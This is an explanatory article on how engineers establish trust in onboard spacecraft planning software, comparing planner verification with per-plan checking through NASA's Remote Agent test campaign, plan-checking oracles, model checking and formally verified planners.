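# Verifying the planner or checking each plan in spacecraft autonomy

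## What is a spacecraft planner, and what are the two ways to trust it?

A spacecraft planner is software that turns a set of goals and a description of the spacecraft's current state into a plan, which is a set of activities with start times, durations and the conditions each one needs. Some planners run on Earth, where they help mission staff prepare the next set of instructions. A few have run on the spacecraft's own computer, which engineers call onboard planning. In onboard planning, no person approves the plan before it runs. The spacecraft's safety then depends on the plans a search program produces, and engineers need some reason to believe those plans are safe.

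### Commands written on Earth

Most spacecraft follow a list of timed commands written by people on the ground and do no planning themselves. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how this worked in the late 1990s, when a large and highly skilled operations team built each sequence to satisfy every known operational constraint. Trusting such a sequence takes little extra work, because people have already checked every command before it leaves Earth.

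The arrangement is expensive, though. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) reports that traditional planetary missions such as Galileo at Jupiter and Cassini at Saturn needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people for the whole mission. Sojourner, the small rover that landed on Mars in 1997, had a smaller crew, who became so tired over two months of operations that they made commanding errors and lost chances to do science.

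A fixed list also wastes the spacecraft's time. Until October 2023, every Mars rover worked from a master sequence, which fixes when the rover wakes, naps, heats its motors and begins each activity. Its writers have to predict how long a drive will take and how much battery it will use. They guess high because a bad guess could leave the rover with a flat battery or cold motors. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used, on average, 28 percent less than they were allotted. When a drive ends early under a master sequence, the rover cannot use the time it has gained.

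### Distance and rare contact

This matters mainly because nobody on Earth can watch the rover and adjust its instructions as the day goes on. Mars can be as far as 250 million miles away, by NASA's figure, and a radio signal travels at about 186,000 miles a second, so a command can take about 22 minutes to arrive. At that distance, an operator waits about 45 minutes for a reply. The wait is much longer for Voyager 1, which reached a distance of one light-day in November 2026. Its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, that it now takes two days to diagnose anything on the spacecraft.

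Besides the delay, there is no contact at all for much of the time. Parjan and Gaines point out that both the frequency and the bandwidth of communication limit what operators can do. Muscettola and colleagues add that time on the deep-space antenna network is costly and that planets can block the signal. They give the example of Cassini, which had to enter orbit around Saturn with no human help because Saturn would stand between the spacecraft and Earth during the manoeuvre.

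Onboard planning addresses this by having operators send the spacecraft goals to achieve within a given period, instead of instructions for each instant. Nayak and colleagues explain that operators do not know the exact conditions on the spacecraft, whereas the onboard software has fresh information about the battery, the temperatures and the state of the instruments, so it can work out the details. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, argue that onboard planning would also allow work that ground control cannot do, such as having a rover respond to a dust storm while the storm is still there.

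### One request, from goal to command

The Remote Agent, an experiment that NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, is a convenient example because its builders described each step. The cycle starts with the executive, the onboard program that carries out a plan by issuing commands and watching the results. According to Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, the executive first puts the spacecraft into an idle state, which it can hold indefinitely without harm, and then requests a plan. The request contains the spacecraft's current state and the time at which the plan should begin, typically one to four hours later to give the planner time to work. Another component looks up the goals for the coming period in a list covering the whole experiment and passes them, with the state, to the planner.

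Suppose one goal is a picture of an asteroid, which the probe needs to work out its own position. The planner's domain model describes the spacecraft's activities, resources and constraints, including what taking a picture involves. Muscettola and colleagues print the model's entry for this activity. The camera must be healthy, in its ready mode, and idle immediately before and after the picture. The spacecraft must hold a constant orientation for the whole exposure. The activity uses 140 units of the available electrical power, and its length depends on the exposure time and camera settings. Elsewhere, they add that the main engine must be off because it would shake the camera.

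The entry lists conditions but doesn't say how to meet them, so the planner searches for a way. It puts the picture on the timeline, but this conflicts with the probe pointing its antenna at Earth, so the planner inserts a turn. The turn has its own conditions, and its duration depends on where it starts and ends. The planner gets the duration by querying the attitude control software. If the turn now runs past the time available for the picture, the planner undoes its most recent choice and tries another, which is called chronological backtracking. It decides which choice to try first using rules of thumb supplied by the programmers. The search ends when the planner has a set of activities that achieves the goals and breaks no constraint in the model, or when time runs out.

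Everything specific to Deep Space 1, including details about cameras and asteroids, is in the domain model and the rules of thumb, so engineers can reuse the search program for another mission by writing a new model. This separation means that a bad plan can have two different causes. The program may have a bug and violate a constraint that is correct in the model, or it may work perfectly with a model that is wrong about the spacecraft.

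The finished plan goes to the executive. The plan usually leaves the executive some choices, such as when to start an activity within a given window. The executive breaks each activity down into commands, sends them, and compares what happens with what should have happened. If one method fails, it tries another. If it cannot make the plan work, it drops the plan, returns the spacecraft to a safe standby state, and requests a new plan that starts from that state and accounts for whatever is now broken. The plan also contains an activity that starts the next round of planning, so when things go well, the cycle continues without a signal from Earth.

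Smith and colleagues write that, as a result, people had no opportunity to intervene between the making of a plan and its execution. Despite the distance, the spacecraft could send each plan to Earth for review, but it would have to wait for the next contact and then for the reply. By then, the battery charge and temperatures on which the plan was based would have changed. A spacecraft that had just lost a piece of equipment would sit in standby until somebody on Earth had read its new plan. Reviewing every plan would defeat most of the purpose of onboard planning.

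### A claim about all plans, or about this one

Engineers establish trust in software through verification and validation. Verification shows that the software meets its specification, and validation shows that the software, including its specification, does what the mission needs. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions*, part of the agency's software engineering requirements, summarizes verification as "you built it right" and validation as "you built the right thing". If the domain model lists a picture as using 140 units of power and the planner never schedules a picture without 140 units available, the planner passes verification on that point. If the real camera uses 200 units, validation has failed, and further work on the planner's code will not reveal the problem.

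Smith and colleagues call a plan correct if it commands the spacecraft in a manner consistent with accepted requirements. They list three conditions for every plan to be correct. The domain model must entail the requirements, so that any plan that obeys the model also obeys them. The planner must enforce the model, and someone must have made sure that the requirements are complete and correct.

Engineers have two strategies for making a spacecraft safe. They can verify the planner, which means making a claim about every plan the software could produce, or they can check each plan before it runs, which requires a claim about only that plan.

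The first claim is much larger because it has to cover everything the planner might do, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. Smith and colleagues estimate that the Remote Agent's planner and model had billions of possible inputs and outputs. A mathematical proof would cover them all. Testing provides weaker support, because engineers run the planner on a sample of inputs and infer from good results that the rest will be good too. Both belong to the first strategy because both aim at a conclusion about the planner that will still hold in new situations.

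The second strategy needs a plan checker, a program separate from the planner that tests whether a given plan meets stated constraints. Researchers in automated planning usually call it a "plan validator". Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, describe validators as relatively small, independent programs that confirm whether a candidate plan solves the intended problem. The independence matters because the checker tests the plan in the same way regardless of how the planner found it, even if the planner's search has bugs.

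The two strategies are easy to confuse because the same program can serve both. The Remote Agent team wrote software that automatically checked whether a plan satisfied the requirements, and they ran it on test plans on the ground to gather evidence about the planner. Had they installed it on the probe to reject bad plans before execution, it would have supported a claim about each plan instead. The strategies differ in when the check happens and what follows a failure. If a plan fails in testing, an engineer looks for a bug, but in flight the plan has to be stopped.

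The choice of strategy changes the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the safety claim to hold. The trusted base includes the planner's code when the claim is about the planner, but when the claim is about the plan, the checker and its list of constraints replace that code, which is an improvement to the extent that they are simpler. Under either strategy, the trusted base also includes the information about the spacecraft's current state and the executive, which could carry out a safe plan incorrectly. If the checker takes its constraints from the planner's own domain model, neither program will catch an error in that model.

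### A wrong plan, or no plan in time

Smith and colleagues describe two broad ways a planner can fail. It can produce an incorrect plan, or it can fail to produce any plan within the time allowed. They called producing a plan in time "convergence."

These failures need different remedies. A checker can catch an incorrect plan, but it can't help when the planner produces no plan, and each plan it rejects leaves the spacecraft without one. Rejecting a bad plan is a good trade if the spacecraft can wait safely, as in the Remote Agent's idle state, because the worst outcome is then lost time. It is a poor trade when waiting is itself dangerous. Muscettola and colleagues stress that orbital mechanics sets deadlines with no second chance, such as the one for entering orbit, and a spacecraft that misses it while in safe standby will fly past its planet and lose the mission.

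Engineers who verify the planner have to argue separately that it will not return a bad plan and that it will return a plan when the spacecraft needs one. A proof that all its plans are safe does not show that it will return one, because a planner that never returned any plan would never return a bad one. Engineers cannot expect to rule out failures to find a plan completely. The number of combinations a planner may have to search grows exponentially, and Smith and colleagues conclude that there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it within the limit. They asked only that testing show that the planner converges on all of the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the others.

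### On the ground and on board

How much of this matters depends on where the planner runs. The Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, used a planner called MAPGEN that ran on Earth. It prepared the plans that controllers sent up at the start of each sol, or Martian day, a job people had previously done mostly by hand. Brat and Jonsson report that it reduced human effort, sped up the work and increased the scientific return, though mission managers were slow to accept it and validation was one of the main obstacles. When the planner is on the ground, people can read each plan before sending it to the rover, run it through a simulator, change the parts they dislike, or discard it and write their own. They can also write their own if the planner doesn't find a plan in time.

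When a plan is ready aboard the spacecraft, no one is there to check it. A program has to do the checking, and people have to decide, before launch or at the last contact, exactly what that program will test. The response to a rejected plan also has to be automatic, whether the planner generates another or the spacecraft stays in standby until Earth is next in view.

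## What did NASA learn from testing the Remote Agent planner?

The Remote Agent team tried to establish trust in the planner itself, mainly by testing it on the ground. They had little precedent to draw on. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes the planner as the first to operate in interplanetary space, and Smith and colleagues found that little of the existing work on verifying critical software applied to planners. Smith and colleagues are frank about how much the tests left open, so their account gives a fair idea of how far testing can support a claim about every plan a program might produce.

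### Small plans, billions of inputs

The planner laid out each plan as parallel timelines, one for each thing it had to track, such as where the spacecraft was pointing, the camera's mode and the power in use. Each timeline held a sequence of activities and states, and rules in the domain model linked what happened on one timeline to what happened on the others. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues print the rule for thrusting with the ion engine, the probe's main engine, in *Remote Agent Experiment*. The engine must be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the spacecraft must point in a constant direction throughout, and thrusting uses 2,416 watts.

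The finished plans were fairly small, each with 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out and 90 to 134 constraints. Finding a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's slow processor.

The planner's inputs included its listed goals, the spacecraft's state, the start time, the turn durations, and further goals that the navigation software added during the search. They also included a setting for the minimum length of an activity and a seed for the random numbers used to make some of the choices in the search. Smith and colleagues described all of these inputs with 20 parameters. Several, including the start time, could take a huge or infinite number of values, so a test engineer picked a few for each, such as six turn durations between 30 and 1,200 seconds.

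Even these few values produce billions of combinations. The team got through about ten cases per working day, so at that rate a billion cases would take about 400,000 years.

Testers of conventional flight software can try to exercise every path through the program. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) argue in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that this is not feasible for software that must respond sensibly in an immense number of situations. They recommend testing around chosen scenarios and validating the model separately.

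Testers who can run only a sample want to know how good it is. Smith and colleagues knew of no way to measure how thoroughly a set of tests had covered a domain model, and they had no time to invent one. Programmers often measure coverage by the share of the code that the tests have run, but this measure suits a planner poorly. The search program is the same for every mission, and a few plans might run most of it, while the interactions between constraints in the domain model vary.

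### One value at a time, then two

The testers fell back on all-pairs testing, a method that had worked for conventional software. It uses a set of cases in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. This takes few cases because each one covers many pairs at once. For example, a case with 20 parameters covers 190 pairs. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred are enough even for a system with eighty or more parameters.

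Each of these cases differs from the normal scenario in several ways at once, so when one failed, the team often couldn't tell which difference was responsible, especially if the planner had returned no plan. They therefore built another set, called "all-values". It starts with a baseline case known to give a valid plan, and every other case changes exactly one parameter from that baseline. If parameter *i* has *vᵢ* values, the set needs 1 + Σ(*vᵢ* − 1) cases, which is the baseline plus one case for each alternative value.

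When an all-values case failed, the changed value was obviously the cause. If an all-pairs case with the same value also failed, the analyst provisionally assumed the same cause and investigated further only if the case still failed after the repair.

A program generated 126 all-pairs cases and 119 all-values cases, leaving out combinations that the rules of the experiment made impossible. The team added 22 cases to test the planner's connections with other software. These total 267, although Smith and colleagues report running and analyzing 289.

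All-pairs testing will expose a bug that depends on one value or on two values together, provided the tester included those values. A bug that needs three particular values shows up only if some test case combines them. The team found one that depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period for photographing asteroids, and the time needed to turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. Presumably the planner had trouble when the startup and the turn only just fitted into the time available, or only just failed to. If so, no two of the values would be enough to reveal the bug.

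The all-pairs tests missed this bug, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three times would have shown which values to test. But writing that equation requires studying the domain model, whereas all-pairs testing treats the planner as a black box.

### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by kind and by how the team found them. The "other ways" category covers the 22 interface cases and all the bugs people happened to notice during development.

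| Kind of bug | All-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| The search program itself | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The systematic tests (all-values and all-pairs together) found 88 percent of the bugs that led to an incorrect plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the interfaces and the search program. Changing one value at a time revealed most of the bugs that the systematic tests found. It was less effective at finding failures to produce a plan, and Smith and colleagues suggest this is because such failures often come from several constraints interacting.

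They also infer that testing triples would add even less than testing pairs, which made only a modest contribution. That may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Tests built from pairs seldom expose a bug that requires a combination of three values, so such bugs would be rare in the table even if they were common in the planner. The 88 percent figure should be read with the same caution, because it is a share of the bugs found by any method, and nobody knows how many were left.

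Published counts of where the bugs lay differ. Smith and colleagues attribute 57 of 193 bugs to the search program, while Bernard and colleagues attribute less than 10 percent of the planner's 233 problem reports to the search program and about 45 percent to the domain model. The two groups must have classified the problems differently. Bernard and colleagues add that the last report about the search program came in September 1998, but other problems with the planner kept appearing until shortly before the flight.

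The testers' work, rather than computer time, limited the number of cases. In a typical cycle of 5.6 working weeks, running all the cases and the programs that analyzed them took a tenth of a week. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, largely because other developers kept changing the format of the planner's inputs, sometimes without telling them. They spent much of the remaining time working out why cases had failed.

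Failures to produce a plan took the longest to diagnose because there was no plan to examine. The analyst had to check the record of the search for excessive backtracking, or compare it with the record of a similar case that had succeeded. Smith and colleagues estimated that this work took eight to ten days in a typical cycle, compared with two or three for incorrect plans, where the checking software could identify the activities at fault.

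### The goals change two months before flight

With so few cases, the team had to guess which goals would be used in flight. They built most of the tests as variations on two lists of goals, one for a 12-hour exercise meant to build the mission staff's confidence and one for the main experiment, planned to last six days. Smith and colleagues considered the risk of guessing wrong appropriate because goals for space missions are usually set well in advance. They acknowledge that the strategy gave high confidence for inputs close to those lists but very low confidence for other sets of goals.

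In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project changed its requirements. Nayak and colleagues explain that the project no longer wanted the Remote Agent to switch off the camera, because of concerns about thermal effects, and that it limited thrusting to about 12 hours so the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team compressed the six days into two and dropped five of the goals.

The shorter schedule was harder to plan. The six-day version had slack between activities, which let the planner fit activities in without undoing earlier choices. Without that slack, the planner had to backtrack, and sometimes it was still "thrashing", in the team's word, when time ran out. The testers had also assumed that no turn would last over 20 minutes, when real turns could take over an hour. Nayak and colleagues count 22 requests to change the planner that arose in 1999 outside the formal tests.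 In the vast majority, the planner was operating correctly but could not find a plan in time.

Smith and colleagues write both that the new goals exposed no new bugs and that they caused new cases where the planner failed to converge. These statements are compatible if a search that works as designed but runs out of time doesn't count as a bug. The distinction hardly matters for the spacecraft, which has no plan either way. Most of these late failures also seem to be missing from the table above, which lists only one failure to produce a plan that was found outside the systematic tests. If so, the 88 percent figure overstates how good the tests were.

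It was too late to rebuild the test suite around the new goals, so the team designed the two-day schedule to avoid the interactions they knew to be harmful. They then concentrated on when a fault might force the planner to start again, which they could not control. Bernard and colleagues count 172,800 possible moments, one for every second of the two days. The team used their knowledge of the domain model to pick, by hand, 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near and between them.

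The cases revealed two more bugs. The team also used them to estimate that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days, and prepared contingency procedures in case that happened. This estimate was the closest the campaign came to measuring risk. The team could make it because they had derived the cases from the structure of the model, and the goals, model and code had all stopped changing by then.

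Test results apply only to the version tested, and any repair might introduce a new fault. From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed change to the Remote Agent. It turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to fly software with a known bug and accept limits on the goals so that the bug would not arise.

### A program that checked the plans

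Testing would have been impractical if people had needed to read every plan, so the team used test oracles, which are programs that decide whether a test result is correct. The oracle for convergence was trivial, since a case passed if the planner produced a plan within the time limit. Deciding whether the plan was correct took more work. Feather and Smith describe the plan checker they built to do this in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*.

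The checker first loads the finished plan into a database, which then holds every activity with its timeline and its start and end. Next, it turns each rule into a query on that database. One rule in the domain model says that periods of thrusting and idling in the ion engine's schedule must follow one another without gaps. Part of it, written as logic, reads:

∀*x* (Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ Meets(*x*, *y*)))

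In words, for every idle period *x* there is some thrusting period *y* that begins exactly when *x* ends. A separate formula requires a thrusting period that ends exactly when *x* begins. Because the two are separate, the tester can tell from a failure which half of the rule the plan broke. Statements like these, about "every" and "some", belong to first-order logic. All the constraints in the Deep Space 1 model had the same general form, in which one kind of activity requires another with a given timing relative to it.

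There were more than 200 constraints, and the team expected them to keep changing, so Feather and Smith wrote a translator that produced the queries automatically from the domain model. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. Over the campaign they checked thousands of test cases.

A simple pass or fail gave too little information. A plan with no thrusting satisfies every rule about thrusting but provides no evidence that the planner handles thrusting properly, so the checker listed such cases separately. Some rules also applied beyond the end of the plan. If a plan ended with an idle period, the thrusting that had to follow would belong to the next plan, so the checker recorded that condition as still to be met.

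The checker could have bugs too. Feather, who was not a planning expert, began with a plan that an expert had already vetted, so any error the checker reported probably came from a bug in the checker. Errors that the checker missed were harder to notice, so Feather inserted errors into genuine plans to see whether it caught them.

Each plan also recorded the constraints behind its activities. The checker compared this record with the constraints it had identified as relevant, and the two had to match exactly. A mismatch exposed an error in either the planner or the checker.

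### Rules from outside the model

A plan that passes all the translated rules obeys the domain model. This is useful evidence that the search program worked correctly, but the model may still be wrong about the spacecraft. Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself. They wanted a separate specification that people who knew the spacecraft could easily check.

They wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, separately from the model, and gave spacecraft engineers an English version to review. The checker tested the plans against these requirements as well. A plan that satisfied the model but broke a requirement pointed to a mistake in the model, or possibly in the requirement.

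Smith also used the checker on rules that the model could express only indirectly. The planner's constraint language was deliberately limited, so the modelers sometimes had to break one fairly obvious rule into several less obvious ones. The database language had no such restriction, so Smith wrote the original rule as a single query and ran it on the plans to test whether the separate rules together had the intended effect.

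Smith and colleagues admit that this was not foolproof. The requirements might be incomplete, and the English wording the engineers approved might not match the logic the checker applied. A rule nobody thought of would be missing from both the model and the requirements, so the checker would pass a dangerous plan.

### Why the checker stayed on the ground

The campaign combined the two strategies by using a plan checker to gather evidence about the planner. Smith and colleagues note that passing the tests gives confidence in the planner's other plans only if the test cases are a representative sample. The checker could show that the tested plans were correct, but not that they were representative, which nobody knew how to measure.

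A checker on the probe would have tested each plan before it ran, so it would not have needed a representative sample. Feather and Smith describe their checker only as a testing tool, as does NASA Tech Briefs (2001), and neither account mentions using it to stop a plan in flight. Bernard and colleagues report automated checking of flight rules, but this was also part of the ground tests, in which engineers reviewed the commands that the Remote Agent issued in its expected scenarios. In flight, a single command from Earth or from the probe's conventional fault-protection software would disable the Remote Agent completely.

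Fitting the checker on board might have been difficult in any case, because the Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory and had used about 29 in testing. The checker also would not have helped with the team's biggest worry in the final months, that the planner might not produce a plan at all.

### A clean flight, but no measure of reliability

Mission staff were less comfortable with the planner than with any other part of the Remote Agent. To reassure them, the team used an identical copy on the ground to predict what the planner on the probe would do. The prediction failed on May 17, 1999, when the planner on the probe, while making its first plan, backtracked much more than the copy had the day before under conditions the team believed were practically the same.

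The plan was correct. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroids to photograph, which was not the same on the probe as on the ground, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems. Bernard and colleagues took the episode as a sign of robustness. They argue that although nobody had tested that combination of pictures, the team had tested how the planner handled each picture, and that testing the parts of a complex behavior can build confidence in the whole.

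This has some merit, but the bug that needed three values at once is an obvious counterexample, because each part was fine on its own. The episode also shows how easily a planner can receive an input its testers never tried, even on a flight they had rehearsed the day before.

The planner had no faults in flight. A timing fault in the executive stopped the experiment early, but after a second run that week it had met all its objectives. Smith and colleagues count the testing as a success for that reason, and because it had persuaded the flight managers to approve the experiment.

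They write that they "still have no objective measure of the delivered reliability" of the planner and that the tests probably had gaps in coverage. The flight adds little evidence of reliability, since the planner made only a few plans. A planner that got one plan in ten wrong would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing ten good ones in a row.

Smith and colleagues propose several ways to improve the testing. One is to count how many of the model's constraints a set of tests has exercised, much as programmers count the lines of code their tests run. Another is to analyze which goals compete with each other and test those combinations. If two kinds of goal both draw on the battery, for instance, the tester would overload it with many goals of one kind, then many of the other, then a mixture. To measure how well these methods work, engineers could plant known bugs in a planner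 and see how many the tests catch.

Smith and colleagues also estimated how many tests they would need if they did not assume a particular list of goals. Allowing up to three goals of each type would require 140 parameters. All-pairs testing would need 175 cases with three values for each parameter and 337 with five, which is not far from the number the team was already running. The all-values sets would be much larger, at 884 and 1,700 cases. They concluded that all-pairs testing of the full range of goals was feasible, but they could not say whether testing pairs would be enough.

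## Can planning software be proved correct?

A mathematical proof could support a conclusion about every input, which the Remote Agent team's tests could not do. Engineers would reason about the program itself instead of sampling its results.

### Four properties to prove

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid under the domain model, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. It terminates if it always stops, whether or not it finds a plan. A time bound is stricter because it limits how long the planner can take, for example to one hour for any request with up to 25 activities.

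Engineers can prove soundness by induction. Suppose the planner builds a plan step by step and keeps a list of conditions it still has to meet. The engineer first shows that the list contains every unmet condition when the search begins, then that this remains true after any step, whether the step adds an activity, moves one or undoes an earlier choice. If the planner returns a plan only when the list is empty, every plan it returns must meet all its conditions. The argument works for any number of steps and any order of choices, so a bad rule of thumb can slow the planner but can't make it unsound.

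Completeness is harder to prove, because the engineer has to show that the planner never abandons a choice that could still lead to a valid plan. A time bound depends on almost everything, including the planner's rules of thumb, the size of the domain model and the processor's speed.

A plan checker can make up for a missing proof of soundness, but not for missing proofs of the other three properties. Only work on the planner itself can guarantee before launch that the planner will produce a plan when the spacecraft needs one, and this is the best reason to attempt a proof.

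Completeness is hard to guarantee within a short time limit. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) note in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that even classical planning, a simple form in which activities have no durations, is PSPACE-complete. Every known method for solving PSPACE-complete problems takes exponentially long in the worst case. Wang and Abdulaziz point out that planning becomes undecidable if the problem includes numerical quantities that can grow without limit, so no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Engineers can therefore hope to prove both completeness and a useful time bound only for problems that are small or have a helpful structure.

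### Prove the engine once, check every model

In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (2000), Pecheur, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed treating the general search program, or "reasoning engine", separately from the domain model. The engine's designers would prove it correct once with a theorem prover, software that helps a person construct a proof and checks every step. Engineers on each mission would then trust the engine as C programmers trust their compiler, and concentrate on their own domain model.

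Pecheur considered theorem provers suitable only for experts working on small designs, because they took so much skill and effort to use. An engine is a reasonable candidate because it usually consists of a few well-documented algorithms and changes little between missions, so the effort of one proof can be spread over many missions. The Remote Agent's history is consistent with this, since problem reports about its search program stopped months before those about the rest of the planner.

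The comparison with a compiler is fair for soundness. Researchers have proved a C compiler, CompCert, correct, although Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. But when a compiler fails to produce a program, the programmer finds out at once and can change the code, while an onboard planner that fails to produce a plan does so in flight, perhaps with a deadline approaching. A proof of soundness covers every mission that uses the engine, but a bound on planning time would need new work for each mission because it depends on the mission's domain model and rules of thumb.

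Pecheur recommended model checking for the domain model. A model checker starts from the possible initial states of a system, applies every change the system allows, and repeats this until it has covered all the states the system can reach. If it finds a state that violates a specified property, it reports the sequence of steps that led there. The checker runs automatically, so engineers need little expertise once they have a program that translates their domain model into the checker's language.

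Pecheur and two colleagues translated a small planner model of a robot by hand for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. Such models contain rules about timing. In an example from Pecheur's *Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a repair task must start between 10 and 20 time units before the hole becomes fixed. One checker, SMV, finished in about 0.05 seconds, while the other two took around 30 seconds. Planner models allow a great many states at any moment, and SMV was faster because it works with logical conditions that each describe a whole set of states.

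These results were encouraging, but the checkers could not represent durations, so the group left out the timing information. That is a serious omission because many spacecraft rules are about timing. The group then tried UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time, but Pecheur wrote that such tools did not yet scale to models of realistic size.

Model checkers could handle very large untimed models. SMV took less than a minute to check one with about 10⁵⁰ states, which described a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars. The model was built for Livingstone, the Remote Agent's fault-diagnosis program. Every state was within three steps of the start, which made the search much easier.

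Pecheur says that even with a sound engine and a good model, the planner may fail to find a plan, because the problems are so hard that engines use incomplete methods. Model checking the engine and the domain model together would require a simplified model of both, which would be laborious and error-prone to build and probably too large to search. As a compromise, Pecheur suggests "analytic testing". Engineers would run the real planner with a simulated spacecraft, while a search program similar to the one in a model checker would control events such as simulated faults and systematically try the alternatives. This would find failures that a check of the domain model alone would miss, but only in the few scenarios that engineers had time to explore.

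### Brat and Jonsson's substitutes

Five years later, Brat and Jonsson were more pessimistic. They argued that planners search enormous spaces of possibilities for intricate solutions, so trying to check the same spaces with verification tools "seems somewhat futile".

This is a strong objection to model checking a whole planner, but a weaker one to a proof by induction, which doesn't check the possibilities one by one. Brat and Jonsson also acknowledged that verification tools have an advantage over planners, because they can concentrate on one property and treat many states as equivalent. They concluded that engineers should verify the parts of an autonomous system that tools could handle, and they proposed four techniques.

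Static analysis examines code without running it, looking for errors such as reading past the end of an array or using a variable before giving it a value. Brat and Jonsson describe these as the most common kind of programming error in earlier NASA software. Some analyzers can rule out these errors for every possible run, but planners are hard for them to analyze because planners store plans in lists and trees that can keep growing. Brat and Jonsson hoped that new methods, which could track the order of items in certain well-behaved lists, would help.

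They would use model checking on pieces small enough to check this way. A model checker could search the domain model for contradictions and ambiguities, or check that a program controlling a wheel always responds correctly to a given event. At the time, model checkers that worked directly on code could handle a few thousand lines.

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines results about separate parts of a system into a result about the whole. Engineers might assume that the planner never schedules two conflicting activities together, and show that the executive then never runs them together. They must also show that the planner satisfies this assumption, but they never have to search every combined state of the two programs.

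Code synthesis generates a program from a high-level specification. The generator also annotates the code, and an automated theorem prover uses the annotations to certify it. Because engineers control the form of the generated code, they can choose constructs that their verification tools handle well.

These techniques would remove many bugs, including some that could crash the planner. But as Brat and Jonsson describe them, none would prove that every plan is valid or that the planner will find a plan in time. Their paper proposes research, and they acknowledge that work in the area had so far produced few practical results.

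### Planners with machine-checked proofs

Abdulaziz and Kurz came closer to proving a complete planner correct, although only for classical planning. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof step, so bugs elsewhere in the software cannot cause it to accept a false theorem.

Their method turns planning into a logic puzzle known as SAT, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that make a formula true. For a chosen number of steps, an encoder creates a variable for every fact and every action at each step. If the problem involves taking a picture, the formula might include these two conditions:

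*picture*ₜ → *ready*ₜ

*picture*ₜ → *stored*ₜ₊₁

One condition requires the camera to be ready at any step when the spacecraft takes a picture, and another requires the picture to be in storage at the following step. Other conditions describe the initial state, require the goals to hold at the end, and prevent facts from changing unless an action changes them. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions, and a decoder turns these into a plan. If the solver shows that no values work, the planner tries again with more steps.

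Abdulaziz and Kurz proved that any plan the decoder returns is valid, which is soundness. They also proved completeness up to a chosen number of steps, meaning that if a plan exists within that limit, the formula has a solution. The program has about 1,200 lines of code, and the proof has about 17,500.

A complete planner also needs a verified SAT solver and a limit on how many steps to try. Without the limit, a planner given an impossible problem would keep adding steps forever. Another group had already verified a solver, and Abdulaziz and two other colleagues had verified a method for calculating the limit, so Abdulaziz and Kurz describe their encoder as the last missing component. Together, the components would give a planner that is sound and complete and eventually stops, but with no useful guarantee of how soon. In their experiments, Abdulaziz and Kurz used Kissat, a fast but unverified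 solver.

The verified encoder was about ten times slower than Madagascar, a well-established planner that uses the same general method. It also often ran out of memory, even with a limit of four gigabytes, because it built the whole formula before writing any of it out. On Rovers, a standard set of test problems, Kissat solved 233 of the verified encoder's solvable formulas and 270 of Madagascar's. On another set, Transport, it solved 2 and 78. When the verified encoder finished, however, Kissat usually solved its formulas faster than Madagascar's.

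The comparison also revealed a bug in Madagascar. In at least 24 cases, its formula had no solution even though the problem had a plan within the permitted number of steps. A plan checker could not have detected this, because there was no plan to check. The researchers found the bug by comparing Madagascar's answers with reliable ones from the verified encoder.

Spacecraft planning also has to deal with durations and overlapping activities, a problem researchers call temporal planning. In their related work, Wang and Abdulaziz list verified checkers for temporal plans but no verified temporal planner. Their own system instead proves that a problem has no plan. In one of their test problems, a person must mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a single match. The person has only one hand free and can make only one repair at a time. Each repair takes two units of time, so all three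 need six units of light, but the match burns for only five and no plan can succeed.

The system translates the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the problem has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal. An ordinary model checker then searches the network. If it finds that the network cannot reach the goal, it produces a certificate, extra output that a simpler, verified program uses to confirm the answer. For a mission, such a result would distinguish an impossible request from one on which the planner ran out of time.

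Given half an hour for each of 397 unsolvable problems, the system proved that 75 had no plan. UPPAAL proved this for 66, and the other unverified tools for between 2 and 146. The system's result is respectable, but it failed on all 128 problems in one group, in which battery-powered robots carry pallets.

According to Wang and Abdulaziz, the things users still have to trust include Isabelle's core, the program that reads the problem, the one that expands general actions into specific ones, the compiler and the computer. They consider it "most likely infeasible" to verify an entire solver that matches the best unverified ones, because fast solvers contain so many optimizations.

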